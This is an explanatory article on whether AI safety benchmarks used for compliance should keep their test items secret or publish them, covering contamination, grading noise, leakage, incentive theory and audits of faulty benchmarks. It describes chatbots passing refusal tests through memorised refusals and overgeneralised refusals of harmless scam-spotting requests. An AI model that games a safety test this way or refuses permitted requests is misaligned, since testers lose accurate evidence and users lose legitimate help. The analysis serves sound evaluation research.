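# Secret or published test items in AI safety benchmarks used to show compliance

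## What a benchmark consists of and how it becomes a compliance reference

A benchmark is a standard test for AI systems. It has a set of tasks, a rule for marking the answers and a way of turning the marks into a score. Safety benchmarks measure how often a system does something it should not, such as helping a user commit a crime or encouraging self-harm. Researchers mostly use benchmarks to compare systems, but some benchmarks also become compliance references. This happens when a company cites its score to a customer who asks whether a product is safe, or when a regulator accepts the score as evidence that the company has met a duty.

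The second use makes it hard for the test's makers to decide whether to publish the tasks. Developers can train on published tasks, so a high score may mean little, but if the tasks are secret, outsiders can't confirm that the score is right.

### An invented test, from prompt to grade

Suppose a non-profit organisation writes 1,000 prompts to test whether customer-service chatbots will help people commit fraud. One asks for a text message that appears to come from a neighbour's bank and persuades her to reveal her PIN. A test item is a prompt together with its answer key, if it has one. A multiple-choice question has a key, but an open request like this does not, so the organisation writes a rule for judging responses. A response may describe how such scams work, but it violates the rule if it would enable, encourage or endorse one.

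The organisation sends the prompts to a chatbot, the system under test, and collects 1,000 responses. A grader then decides whether each response passes. Human graders are slow and expensive at this scale, so the organisation uses another language model as the grader. In the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), nine countries and the European Union advise evaluators to check such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. The grader's false-safe rate is the share of violating responses that it passes, and its false-unsafe rate is the share of acceptable responses that it marks as violating.

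The grader marks 24 responses as violating, which gives a score of 2.4%. That number means little to a buyer, so the organisation converts it into a grade, using the scheme that *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes for a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. The scheme divides the chatbot's score by that of a reference system and assigns one of five grades based on the ratio. The reference system scores 2.0%, so the chatbot's ratio is 1.2. This earns it a "Good", the grade for ratios between 0.5 and 1.5. Ratios from 1.5 up to 3 get the lower grade of "Fair".

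That grade is uncertain. A grader with a false-unsafe rate of 1% would flag about ten acceptable responses in a run of this size, so ten of the 24 violations may be mistakes. The grade also depends on which prompts are used. A chatbot that fails on 2.4% of all requests of this kind would, by chance, fail on about 1.5% to 3.4% of the prompts in different sets of 1,000. At the top of that range, the ratio is 1.7 and the grade drops to "Fair".

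### Content and design

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, divide a benchmark into content and design. Content covers the items, the answer keys, the decision rule and the method of adding up scores. In the fraud test, these are the 1,000 prompts, the rule the grader applies to identify a violation, and the calculation that converts 24 flags into a grade of "Good". Design covers what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. For the fraud test, this would include a definition of assisting fraud, and perhaps a study showing that chatbots with poor grades also help more fraudsters in ordinary use.

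The organisation can publish its design without revealing any prompts, and outsiders can then object, for instance, that the test covers bank fraud but not investment fraud. Publishing the items does not supply a design. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks for language models, found that many lacked a settled definition of what they measured. Only about half of the articles discussed whether the test was valid.

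Truong and colleagues list scoring thresholds among the things to hide but scoring criteria among the things a transparent design should reveal, so the boundary between the two categories is unclear. This hardly matters on a research leaderboard, but it matters in a compliance reference because a developer can hardly aim for a pass mark it does not know.

### Contamination and overfitting

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in a system's training data. It can happen without bad intent, because developers train on text from much of the internet, including published tests. A contaminated chatbot may refuse the request for the neighbour's PIN only because that request was in its training data.

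Overfitting is a gain on a particular test that does not carry over to new items of the same kind. It can happen without contamination. For example, if a developer tries fifty versions of its chatbot on the same prompts and releases the one that scores best, that score is partly due to luck with those prompts. The released version may still help with harmful requests that were not in the test, such as forging an invoice.

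### Degrees of disclosure

*Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (Vintar, Kuzman Pungeršek and colleagues, 2025) proposes four labels for access to the benchmarks in a registry: fully public, public without answers, closed, and continually changing. Two mixed arrangements are also common, making six in all.

| Degree | What the makers release | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
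| Everything public | Items, keys, grader and scoring code | Every step, down to a single mark |
| Answers withheld | Items only | Whether the items are sensible and cover the subject |
| Practice set plus hidden set | A sample of items; the official ones stay secret | The quality of the sample, and a system's score on it |
| Semi-private | No official items, though developers' servers receive them during testing | The method, the scores and any records the makers choose to release |
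| Fully private | Scores and a description of the method | Whether the method is sound as described |
| Freshly generated | Often the old items, once new ones replace them | Past rounds, after the fact |

Withholding the answers protects a safety test much less than a mathematics test. The right response to nearly every prompt in the fraud test is to decline, so a developer that has the prompts doesn't need the answer key.

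A practice set lets developers prepare, and it can also expose overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of FACTS Grounding, whose makers publish half of the test. A system that does much better on the public half than on the hidden half may have trained on the public items. This inference holds only if the two halves are equally hard. Some makers also keep unused hidden items in reserve to replace those that leak or no longer distinguish between systems.

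The semi-private arrangement exists because most commercial models run only on their developers' computers, so testers have to send the items there. ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs reasoning tests, requires developers to agree not to retain the data. It still calls the items "semi-private" because some leakage remains possible.

In a fully private test, the developer hands over its model instead. *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, describes such a programme. Developers volunteer their models, the agency runs them on data that it keeps sequestered, and it publishes each model's name and score with the dataset, task, metric and uncertainty. This shifts the risk to the developer, which has to trust the tester with its model.

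Fresh items avoid much of this. Makers who draw them from recent news or papers can release the old ones for inspection. But Sculley and colleagues point out that anything already on the internet may have leaked, and that a changing test can change the standard. The changing standard is the bigger worry for a compliance reference, because a grade of "Good" should mean the same in March as in September.

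### Three kinds of checking

An outsider who doubts a score can rerun the same items, write new items to the same specification, or inspect the records of the original run. Each check can catch errors that the others miss.

A rerun that obtains the same result is a reproduction. Publishing a benchmark's items makes reproduction possible but does not guarantee it. A rerun also requires the grader and the same version of the system under test, and even then the result may differ. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of one 95-task test of AI agents under an unchanged configuration. The scores ranged from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a mean of 69.4%, because the agents acted differently from run to run and the grader rewrote its marking criteria each time. If the pass mark had been 70%, the verdict would have depended on which run the tester reported. *CARE-MH* (2026) reports that MentalChat16K,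 a benchmark for mental-health chatbots, could not be fully reproduced because the proprietary models that had graded it were no longer available.

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Rerunning a test measures benchmark accuracy, but a buyer usually cares about generalized accuracy. An outsider can estimate generalized accuracy by building a new set of questions, without seeing any of the original ones, if the test's design is public and precise enough to follow.

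Experience with new test sets is mixed. Sculley and colleagues recall that when researchers assembled fresh images for ImageNet, a heavily used image-recognition benchmark, the ranking of systems stayed very stable. This is less reassuring for a compliance test than for a leaderboard, because a pass mark depends on the score, and every score can fall without changing the ranking. Matching the difficulty of two sets also takes a lot of work. ARC Prize calibrated its 2025 sets using more than 400 human testers and expected scores to differ by under one percentage point. The ARC Prize testing policy now allows a gap of 3 points between public and semi-private scores on that version. It allows 10 points on the version before it and 15 on the version after it, where the sets differ more in difficulty.

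The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping every input and output from a benchmark run, along with the grader's log, the model version, the provider, the code version and all settings. An inspector can use these records to find faults that the total score doesn't show, such as a system that looked up the answers online or a grader that misread refusals. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) treats this check as quality control, to be done before anyone interprets the result.

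Because the records contain the test items, *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) proposes anonymising transcripts and giving independent evaluators controlled access to them. *GUIGuard-Bench* (2026), a privacy test for agents that operate a computer screen, publishes only total scores for its private items and proposes tying each run to fixed versions of the dataset, code, prompts and grader. An auditor with access could later confirm which test was run, but everyone else would see only the version numbers.

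### How a benchmark gains weight

The simplest way for a benchmark to become a compliance reference is through a buyer's questionnaire, in which a purchasing department asks each supplier for its grade. Ghosh and colleagues designed a single overall grade for nontechnical people who make this kind of yes-or-no decision. A contract clause goes further by requiring the supplier to maintain the grade and allowing the customer to withhold payment or end the contract if it falls.

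A certification label lets people who will never read the test see the grade. MLCommons compares its work with the New Car Assessment Program, which awards stars for crash safety, and notes that five-star cars went from a negligible share to more than 86% of one large market over several decades. The comparison is somewhat too favorable to AI tests, because a manufacturer that designs for a crash test has to build a stronger car, while a developer that trains on 1,000 known prompts may change little except its system's answers to them.

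A benchmark can also become a compliance reference through formal standards. The international bodies ISO and IEC publish standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, which sets out objectives and procedures for managing AI. MLCommons presents benchmarks, including its own, as the way to turn such objectives into metrics, and it takes part in work on the ISO 42119 series on AI testing. If a standard in that series cited a benchmark, every company that adopted the standard would encounter the benchmark.

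Regulators also issue guidance. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft in January 2026 that is voluntary but meant in part to inform procurement. Such guidance can quickly become binding, because a buyer only has to copy it into a contract. Statutes are the most binding references to benchmarks. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes the EU's AI Act as the most notable law to incorporate benchmarks, and predicts that they will be used in audits under European and British rules for online platforms.

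Sometimes a benchmark becomes a standard without anyone deciding that it should. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how RealToxicityPrompts, a test of offensive language, became the presumed standard in its field because it was widely used, although it relies on an outside scoring service that is due to close.

However a benchmark becomes a compliance reference, people treat it differently once its results have consequences. The chatbot's developer gains little from training on the fraud benchmark's prompts while the benchmark is a research exercise, but gains far more from the same effort once the grade decides a large contract. Truong and colleagues describe the developer as an agent who puts effort where the score brings rewards, which may be investment and attention, or avoiding a poor safety grade.

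The same contract gives a developer with a disappointing grade a reason to dispute it. The grader may well have flagged some responses by mistake, but the developer cannot show this without seeing them, and showing them to the developer reveals part of the test. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) proposes that companies relying on benchmarks for compliance disclose the spread of item difficulty, any contamination checks, the credentials of the people who wrote the hardest items and the date of the last update, while live items could stay private. These disclosures help a critic of the test as a whole, but they are of little use to a developer who disputes the grading of a particular response.

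There are four positions on how to handle this conflict. Sculley and colleagues would give up reproducibility where it conflicts with protection against leaks. Advocates of full publication, whose case Truong and colleagues summarise without accepting, hold that any hidden part invites bias and favours insiders, and that makers should deal with contamination by continually adding new items. Truong and colleagues want a benchmark's content kept private and its design made public. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) holds that trust, contracts and promises not to log data may never be enough, and proposes using cryptography and secure hardware so that a tester can run secret items on a secret model without either side revealing its secret to the other.

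## The case for keeping test items secret

People who favour secret test items argue that a score is good evidence about a system only if the items are new to the system. Otherwise the score may partly reflect memory, and nobody can tell how much from the score alone. The organisers of a session on private benchmarks at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, add that developers optimise for well-known tests and report the results that make them look good. Secrecy closes the easiest route to contamination, which is downloading the test. The organisers go slightly too far when they argue that contamination becomes "impossible by design" if makers never release the items. Scam messages are a common subject online, so a developer's training data could contain a close copy of an item from the invented fraud test even if nobody had leaked it.

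### Leakage as the worst fault

Sculley and colleagues make the fullest version of this case. They define leakage as any route by which a system can use information it should not have, and contamination is one kind. Their evidence comes from more than a decade of contests on Kaggle, an AI competition platform that employed all of them. In one contest, teams had to find simulated alien signals in radio-telescope data. The organisers had carefully matched the simulated signals to the background noise, but their software stored the signals at a slightly lower numerical precision, which was enough to tell the two apart. In an earthquake-prediction contest, a few teams gained an advantage from a research paper that described the test data with summary statistics and a graph. This suggests that a full description of a test can leak useful information even if its items stay secret.

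Kaggle staff argue that leakage matters more for chatbots than it did for older systems because people now expect more of a test. Researchers used to ask whether a system could handle new examples drawn from the same population as its training data. People who use a general chatbot want to know how well it handles tasks unlike those in its training data. A test item that is too similar to something in that data is spoiled, even if it isn't an exact copy. Every major language model they had tested showed detailed knowledge of Kaggle's standard test datasets.

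One proposed rule of thumb, a strict one, is that an evaluation has leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model over a network. By this rule, a hidden test set leaks the first time its makers send it to a commercial chatbot, whatever the chatbot's developer has promised.

Keeping test items secret makes results harder to reproduce, because an outsider who reruns the same items is running a leaked test. Sculley and colleagues compare this conflict to the uncertainty principle in physics, and conclude that a published, unchanging benchmark cannot be both reproducible and protected from leaks. If the field has to choose, they would protect the test from leaks. They think others should be able to repeat the procedure instead of the same items. Organisers would write new tasks, and many teams would attempt them at the same time, ideally by handing over models that the organisers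 run without a network connection. In the Konwinski Prize, a programming contest, the organisers froze the submitted models for three months and then tested them on software problems that users had reported in the meantime.

This approach suits a contest better than a compliance benchmark, because a supplier that needs a grade in March can't wait for a competition in September. Sculley and colleagues acknowledge that a competition's results apply to only one point in time. Kaggle, which Google owns, would benefit if the field took their advice.

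### How memorised items turn a fail into a pass

A short calculation shows how much leakage can matter. Suppose that a system has memorised a share *c* of the items and passes all of those. It passes a share *a* of the rest on its merits. Its score is then:

score = *c* + (1 − *c*)*a*

If a system has memorised 30% of the items (*c*) and answers 60% of the rest correctly (*a*), its score is 30% + 70% × 60%, or 72%. With a pass mark of 70%, it passes a test that it would have failed by ten points without memorisation. Memorising a quarter of the items would have been enough to pass.

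If a system has memorised a share *c* of the test items and would otherwise score *a*, memorising raises its score by *c*(1 − *a*), so weak systems gain the most. When 30% of the items are memorised, a system that would otherwise score 90% gains three points, and one that would otherwise score 40% gains 18. Contamination therefore narrows the differences that a buyer is looking for, even if every system has memorised the same share.

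Memorising test items can also raise a safety grade. For example, a chatbot that violates the fraud test's rule on 4% of new prompts, compared with 2% for the reference system, has a ratio of 2.0 and should get a "Fair". If it has memorised how to handle 30% of the test's prompts, its measured rate drops to 2.8%, the ratio falls to 1.4 and the grade rises to "Good".

A chatbot that memorises a safety test usually memorises refusals. Suppose that the fraud prompts are online and that a developer collects them, pairs each with a polite refusal and adds the pairs to its training data. The developer may not intend to cheat, because training on harmful requests paired with refusals is an ordinary way to make a chatbot safer. The chatbot may learn not to help people trick others out of money, or it may only learn to decline these particular sentences. It would refuse the published prompts in either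 case, but if it has only learned the sentences, it may still help a real fraudster who asks for a fake message from a landlord instead of a bank.

Refusals should also be easier to memorise than answers, because a system that recognises a prompt from the fraud test can nearly always give the same two-sentence reply. A chatbot can also overgeneralise and refuse any request that mentions a bank, including one for advice on spotting scams. If all the test items are harmful requests, this chatbot also gets full marks.

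### Experiments with planted test items

Makers of a public test rarely know *c*, because developers seldom let outsiders search their training data. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* by deliberately contaminating models. They trained small language models from scratch on web text mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH benchmark's test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They trained a separate model for each combination of model size and number of copies.

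Up to about ten copies made little difference to the scores, but at around 100 copies the scores rose to the maximum. The researchers then reworded the problems while keeping the numbers, or changed the numbers while keeping the words. Scores fell back to the level of the uncontaminated models, which solved almost nothing, so the whole gain had come from memory. In terms of the formula, *a* was close to zero and the score measured *c*.

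The models had at most 344 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models, so the threshold of 100 copies may not hold for larger ones. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, which suggests that a commercial model might need fewer. But further training on fresh text diluted the effect, and commercial developers train on a great deal of text, so their models might need more. A single copy made the models better at predicting the text of the solutions but hardly changed their scores, so one stray copy of a test may do less damage than people fear.

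A model picks each next word with some randomness, which its operator can turn up or down. Turning it up may disrupt memorised refusals less than memorised proofs, because refusals are usually short. Schaeffer and colleagues trained their largest model on 316 copies of a mathematics test, then turned up the randomness. Accuracy fell by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens (word fragments), and by almost 100% on solutions of 400 tokens. The experiment did not include refusals, so extending the result to them is an inference.

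Some safety tests penalize a system for declining to answer. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 1,100 medical tasks based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists. The benchmark counts an omission as a harm if it could hurt the patient, and a system that recommended nothing would risk severe harm in 37% of cases. To cheat on this test, a developer needs the experts' answers as well as the questions.

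Wu and colleagues released 30% of the benchmark and kept 70% private. They then built two systems to exploit the public cases. They pasted those cases and the experts' recommendations into the prompt of Gemini 3.5 Flash, a Google model, along with each question, and they trained MedGemma 1.5 4B, a small medical model, on 330 public examples. Both systems scored almost perfectly on the public cases and much worse on the private ones. None of the 49 systems the researchers evaluated showed this pattern, and scores on the two parts were closely correlated (0.95).

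The experiment is good evidence that a hidden portion can expose crude memorisation, but weaker evidence that real developers don't memorise. The public cases came out on June 16, 2026, and the automated testing took place in May and June, so most of the systems had little or no chance to train on them. Repeating the comparison a year later would be more informative.

### A public benchmark retired in 2026

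The best-known benchmark to be retired recently is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 and that developers widely used to advertise new models. The tasks came from public software projects, whose code many developers train on. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and it advised other developers to do the same.

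OpenAI had its GPT-5 model question OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about each task over 15 turns. For some tasks, each of the three reproduced the original programmer's fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini 3 Flash did so when GPT-5 gave it only a task's identification number. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible.

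Those tasks were almost impossible partly because of faults in the benchmark. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 tasks that an older model often failed, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Many had a grader that rejected correct solutions, for instance because it required a function name that wasn't in the task description. Contamination makes such a fault worse, because a system trained on the original fix can supply the name and pass, while a more capable system that wasn't trained on it fails.

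OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, in its place. Less than five months later, on July 8, the company withdrew that recommendation, according to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* attributes the withdrawal to about 30% of the tasks being broken, not to models having memorised them, so keeping the tasks secret would not have fixed the problem.

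*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) finds that nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks it examines are saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the best systems. Benchmarks curated by experts resisted saturation better, but keeping the test data private made no such difference. A test can saturate because systems have really improved, so this result doesn't contradict the argument that contamination inflates scores. It is, however, evidence that secrecy alone doesn't keep a test useful for longer.

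SWE-bench Verified measures ability, and OpenAI uses such measurements partly to judge how dangerous a model might be. Contamination makes a model look more able than it is, which would lead OpenAI to overestimate the danger. No safety benchmark's retirement has been as well documented as that of SWE-bench Verified, but a leak of safety test items would do more harm, because contamination of a refusal test makes an unsafe chatbot look safe.

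### Secrecy and incentives

Economists also argue for secrecy because it affects where people put their effort, which would be true even if no item ever leaked. Jeremy Bentham made this argument about civil service examinations in 1830: candidates who don't know which part of the syllabus the examiners will choose have to study all of it.

Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model an employer who wants effort on two tasks and a worker who alone knows which task is easier for them. If the employer announces a fixed rate for each task, the worker exploits this knowledge and neglects the harder one. Offering a choice of rates doesn't solve the problem. But the employer can announce two pay rules, each favouring a different task, and say that a coin toss will decide between them after the work is done. A worker who dislikes risk will then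 put effort into both tasks to insure against either result.

A safety test might include two tasks, refusing to help with fraud and responding well to users who talk about self-harm. A developer that finds refusing fraud requests easier will concentrate on that task if it knows how much each counts.

The uncertainty exposes the worker to more risk, and the employer has to pay for that. Ederer and colleagues prove that secrecy is worth this cost only if the worker has private information and is sufficiently risk-averse, and the employer gains much more from balanced effort than from lopsided effort. If any of these conditions is missing, the employer can always find a transparent scheme that does better than the opaque one.

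Two of the conditions seem plausible for AI safety. A developer usually knows its system's weak points better than a tester does, and a chatbot that refuses to help with fraud but encourages self-harm is of little use to a buyer. Risk aversion is harder to assume. A start-up whose only large contract depends on the grade will guard against an unlucky selection of test items, but a company with thousands of customers may not bother.

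Computer scientists use the term "strategic classification" for a related problem, in which people who know how a decision rule works change whatever it measures. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) gives an example in which people have scores from 1 to 100, and those at 50 or above are qualified. Raising a score by one point costs a third of what acceptance is worth and doesn't make anyone better qualified. If the cutoff is 50, people at 48 and 49 will raise their scores to reach it. A cutoff of 52 keeps them out, but then qualified people at 50 and 51 have to bear the cost of raising their scores.

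Now suppose the decision-maker accepts everyone from 51 up, two-thirds of those at 50, one-third of those at 49 and nobody below that. An extra point now raises a person's chances by a third at most, which is worth no more than the effort of gaining it, so nobody has a reason to try. The decision-maker makes some mistakes at 49 and 50. But if there are equally many people at each score, these mistakes do only two-thirds as much harm as the effort wasted under the cutoff of 52. Braverman and Garg prove that the most efficient rule needs this kind of randomness. Geary and Gouk (2025), in *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers*, add that the best randomised rule is never less accurate than the best fixed one.

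Truong and colleagues apply this to benchmarks. If the test set is hidden and changes, a developer that submits the same model twice may get two different scores, so from its point of view the score is partly random. But Braverman and Garg's result supports unpredictable tests more than secret ones, because their decision-maker publishes the odds and keeps back only the final draw. They consider plain secrecy impractical, since information leaks over time. Their scheme also depends on the decision-maker keeping its promise to use those odds, even though a simple cutoff of 50 would be more accurate once nobody is gaming the rule. They add that the law may require identical applicants to get identical outcomes, which would be a problem for a randomized compliance test.

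*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, presents a model made for AI benchmarks. It assumes that a tester knows only some of the tasks that matter and that a developer may know of others. The developer trains for the list if the tester publishes a fixed one, but if the tester draws a task at random from a hidden list, the developer does best by training for everything it believes might be on it. That can include dangers the tester has never thought of. Secrecy therefore works only as long as the developer's guesses are broad.

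A grade based on one random task would be far too noisy to use. Averaging over more tasks reduces the noise but reveals more of the list each round. Truong and colleagues simulated 200 rounds, using 400 tasks from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, and a tester who knew about only four of the eight relevant skills. When the tester's list stayed the same, the developer learned it and drifted further and further from what society needed. When the tester kept adding neglected tasks, the drift peaked and then shrank. In this model, secrecy mostly gives the tester time to find out what the test is missing.

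Other theoretical results favour openness. In *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021) define the "price of opacity" as the extra error that results when a decision-maker hides a rule from people who then try to guess it. They identify conditions under which hiding the rule increases error, and recommend publishing it in those cases. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) finds that when people infer the current rule from past ones, hiding it can multiply the upper limit on the decision-maker's mistakes. In the setting of *Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023), the decision-maker does better by revealing its random choices than by hiding them, because its interests partly align with those of the people it judges.

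Developers and testers also share some interests. A developer that wants a safer chatbot needs to know where the current one fails. If it can read the 24 fraud prompts that its chatbot got wrong, it may notice that most were framed as scenes for a novel, and fix that weakness. It could not learn this from a score of 2.4%. Truong and colleagues concede that the value of opacity depends on whether developers are expected to game a test or to improve. The same developer may do both. A practice set restores some of the lost help if it covers the same weaknesses as the hidden items.

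### Prompts that are dangerous to publish

Some items would be better kept secret even if no developer ever trained on them. People can reuse a prompt that has reliably tricked chatbots into ignoring their safety training, and publishing a benchmark with a thousand such prompts would let anyone download them. A detailed question about making a weapon can show a reader which step is difficult and what to ask next. The answer key may be more dangerous than the question, because a grader checking answers about a pathogen needs a correct one to compare them with.

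This argument is stronger for some subjects than for others. A criminal would learn nothing from the fraud prompt about the neighbour's bank, and the same is probably true of most requests that an ordinary person could think up. But the 24 chatbot responses that the grader flagged may include some persuasive scam messages, so the makers might reasonably publish all the prompts and withhold part of the records.

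Preventing misuse also requires a different kind of secrecy from preventing contamination. To prevent contamination, benchmark makers have to keep items from developers until they retire the set, when they can publish it and let anyone check the old scores. To prevent misuse, they have to keep items from the public, but a developer could see them under an agreement and use them to repair its system. Because a dangerous prompt is still dangerous after it is retired, the makers can never publish it, and outsiders will always need permission to check those scores.

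## The case for publishing test items

Advocates of publication object that outsiders need the makers' permission to inspect a secret test. The makers have little reason to invite the people most likely to find its mistakes. Anyone can look for mistakes in a published test, including developers who scored poorly on it.

The invented fraud test could have several kinds of fault. One of its 1,000 prompts might ask for a text message telling customers to confirm a payment, which a bank employee could have good reason to request. A chatbot that writes the message would fail the item without having done anything wrong. The prompts might all involve PINs and bank accounts, and leave out a scam that is common where people pay by phone, in which a stranger claims to have sent money by mistake and asks for it back. Or half of them might be about tax evasion, which would make the test's name misleading.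 A score of 2.4% wouldn't reveal any of these faults, and a description of the method wouldn't help much, because it covers what the makers meant to write.

### Errors that outsiders found

Several audits have found such faults in public tests. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025) rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of its questions had an error, such as a wrong answer key, more than one right answer or unclear wording. In virology, 57% of the questions they checked were faulty. When they scored leading models on only the sound questions, the ranking changed in some subjects.

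If all those errors were wrong answer keys, a system that knew every correct answer would score about 93.5%. If a regulator set the pass mark at 95%, this system would fail, but one that had also memorised the wrong keys would pass.

Errors in test items do the most damage when the best systems are close to full marks. The test portion of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, has 1,319 items. For *GSM8K-Platinum* (2025), Vendrow and colleagues reread the 219 problems on which at least one leading model had disagreed with the key. They removed 110 and corrected the answers to ten more. A buyer comparing the original scores would have seen no difference between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 405B, which had made 45 errors each. On the cleaned test, Claude made two errors and Llama made 17.

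The way makers select items can raise the share of faulty ones. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of very hard academic questions that Scale AI, a training-data company, and the Center for AI Safety released in 2025. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) objects that the organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had all failed, which puts those five at a disadvantage against any newer model. The filter also favours questions with wrong answer keys, because a capable model's correct answers to them are marked wrong. Suppose that 5% of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong keys, and that the filter removes 80% of the sound questions but none of the faulty ones. That leaves 190 sound questions and 50 faulty ones, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 21%.

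The research organisation FutureHouse examined the exam's chemistry and biology questions in 2025 and estimated that published research contradicted 29% of the answers. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The answer key listed oganesson, an artificial element that may not be a gas. Scientists have made only a few atoms of it. The exam's organisers later commissioned their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers.

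Readers of the items can also find cultural bias. *Global MMLU* (2025) reports that 28% of MMLU questions require culturally specific knowledge, and that about 85% of those requiring geographical knowledge concern North America or Europe. Models ranked differently on the culturally specific questions than on the whole set. Readers can also find that a test doesn't measure what its name suggests. *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues, 2021) examines four public tests of social bias and reports that many items don't make clear what stereotype, if any, they are about.

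A hired panel could do most of this checking under a confidentiality agreement, and would need only a sample of the items to estimate an error rate. Advocates of publication can answer that the test's makers would have to pay for the panel and then release an unflattering result. But publication doesn't guarantee that anyone will check the items either. The MMLU audit first appeared in 2024, almost four years after the test.

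Most of these audits covered knowledge tests. Refusal tests have hardly any answer key to check, so an auditor would look for ambiguous prompts and, if the records of the run were public, for grading mistakes. Stanford's HELM, for instance, releases raw prompts and responses along with its scores.

### Scale AI's closed leaderboards

When the items are secret, outsiders have to judge the people who run the test instead. Scale AI is a good example because it both produces training data for AI developers and ranks their models. In May 2024, *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* introduced the company's SEAL (Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab) leaderboards and described their private datasets as impossible to game.

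Each of Scale's SEAL leaderboards used about 1,000 private examples, according to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*. Except in mathematics, two models answered the same 50 prompts, and human annotators decided which response was better and by how much. The models then received another 50 prompts. Scale interviewed its annotators and tested them on tasks with known answers. A model could enter only if its developer had never received the prompts. Scale reserved the right to make exceptions for major launches and said it would show those models in grey. SEAL started with coding, mathematics, languages and following instructions, and now also covers safety, according to Liu (2025) in *Introducing the 2025 SEAL Models of the Year Awards*.

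Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, argue that such a leaderboard can favour the curator's customers, since the curator sells training data to the firms it ranks. This was true of Scale at the time. Fortune (2025) named Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta among the companies Scale worked with.

A curator that wants to keep its customers has a financial incentive to choose test prompts that suit their models. Bansal and Maini give no evidence that Scale has done this. They suggest that evaluators publicly disclose their financial interests and separate evaluation internally from their work for customers, as financial firms have to.

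A company that runs tests and also sells training data can favour its customers' models without any bad faith. It may use similar prompts for both, in which case its customers' models have been trained on something close to the test. And if its annotators like short answers that end with a caveat, they will write training examples in that style, the customer's model will learn it, and the same annotators will prefer that model when they grade it.

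Bansal and Maini simulated this last effect with AI models. GPT-4o stood in for one company's annotators and Claude 3.5 Sonnet for another's. Each answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a new model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then compared the new models' responses to 805 other queries. GPT-4o chose the model trained on its own answers 50.7% of the time, while Claude chose that same model only 39.1% of the time. In chess-style rating points, the GPT-4o-trained model was 7 points ahead with GPT-4o as the judge and 81 points behind with Claude.

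The judges clearly differed, but the experiment can't show which of them was biased. GPT-4o may have been neutral while Claude favoured its own style, or the model trained on Claude's answers may have been better and GPT-4o marked it down. Bansal and Maini calculate a "self-bias" of 12.9% for GPT-4o and 10.5% for Claude. Both figures come from the same gap of 93 votes, divided by different totals, though Bansal and Maini suggest that the difference may reflect how the two judge. A real company also has many annotators with varied tastes, which should weaken the effect.

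Even a strong bias would largely cancel out if all the ranked developers bought similar amounts of data from the curator. The bias matters more if one developer is much closer to the curator than the rest, as Meta now is to Scale. Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale in June 2025 for a 49% stake. *Meta-backed Scale AI hires former Spotify CFO Paul Vogel* (Estrada, 2026) reports that the stake has no voting rights, that Meta is still a customer, and that Scale's chair, Alexandr Wang, is also Meta's chief AI officer.

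The leaderboards now appear under the name Scale Labs. In October 2026 the site's main page showed 19 of them, and Meta's Muse models led at least five. They took the top three places on DistressBench, which tests how well a model supports people in a crisis, and on the finance and legal tests. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google led most of the others, so the results don't look rigged for Meta, and the Muse models may be good at those tasks. An outsider can investigate by rerunning a test with independent graders, but only if its items are public.

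Scale Labs uses both private and open-source datasets. It has a rule that a model can appear on a leaderboard only the first time its developer encounters the prompts. But the finance leaderboard has two new Muse models above an older one, so the rule either has exceptions or doesn't apply to every leaderboard.

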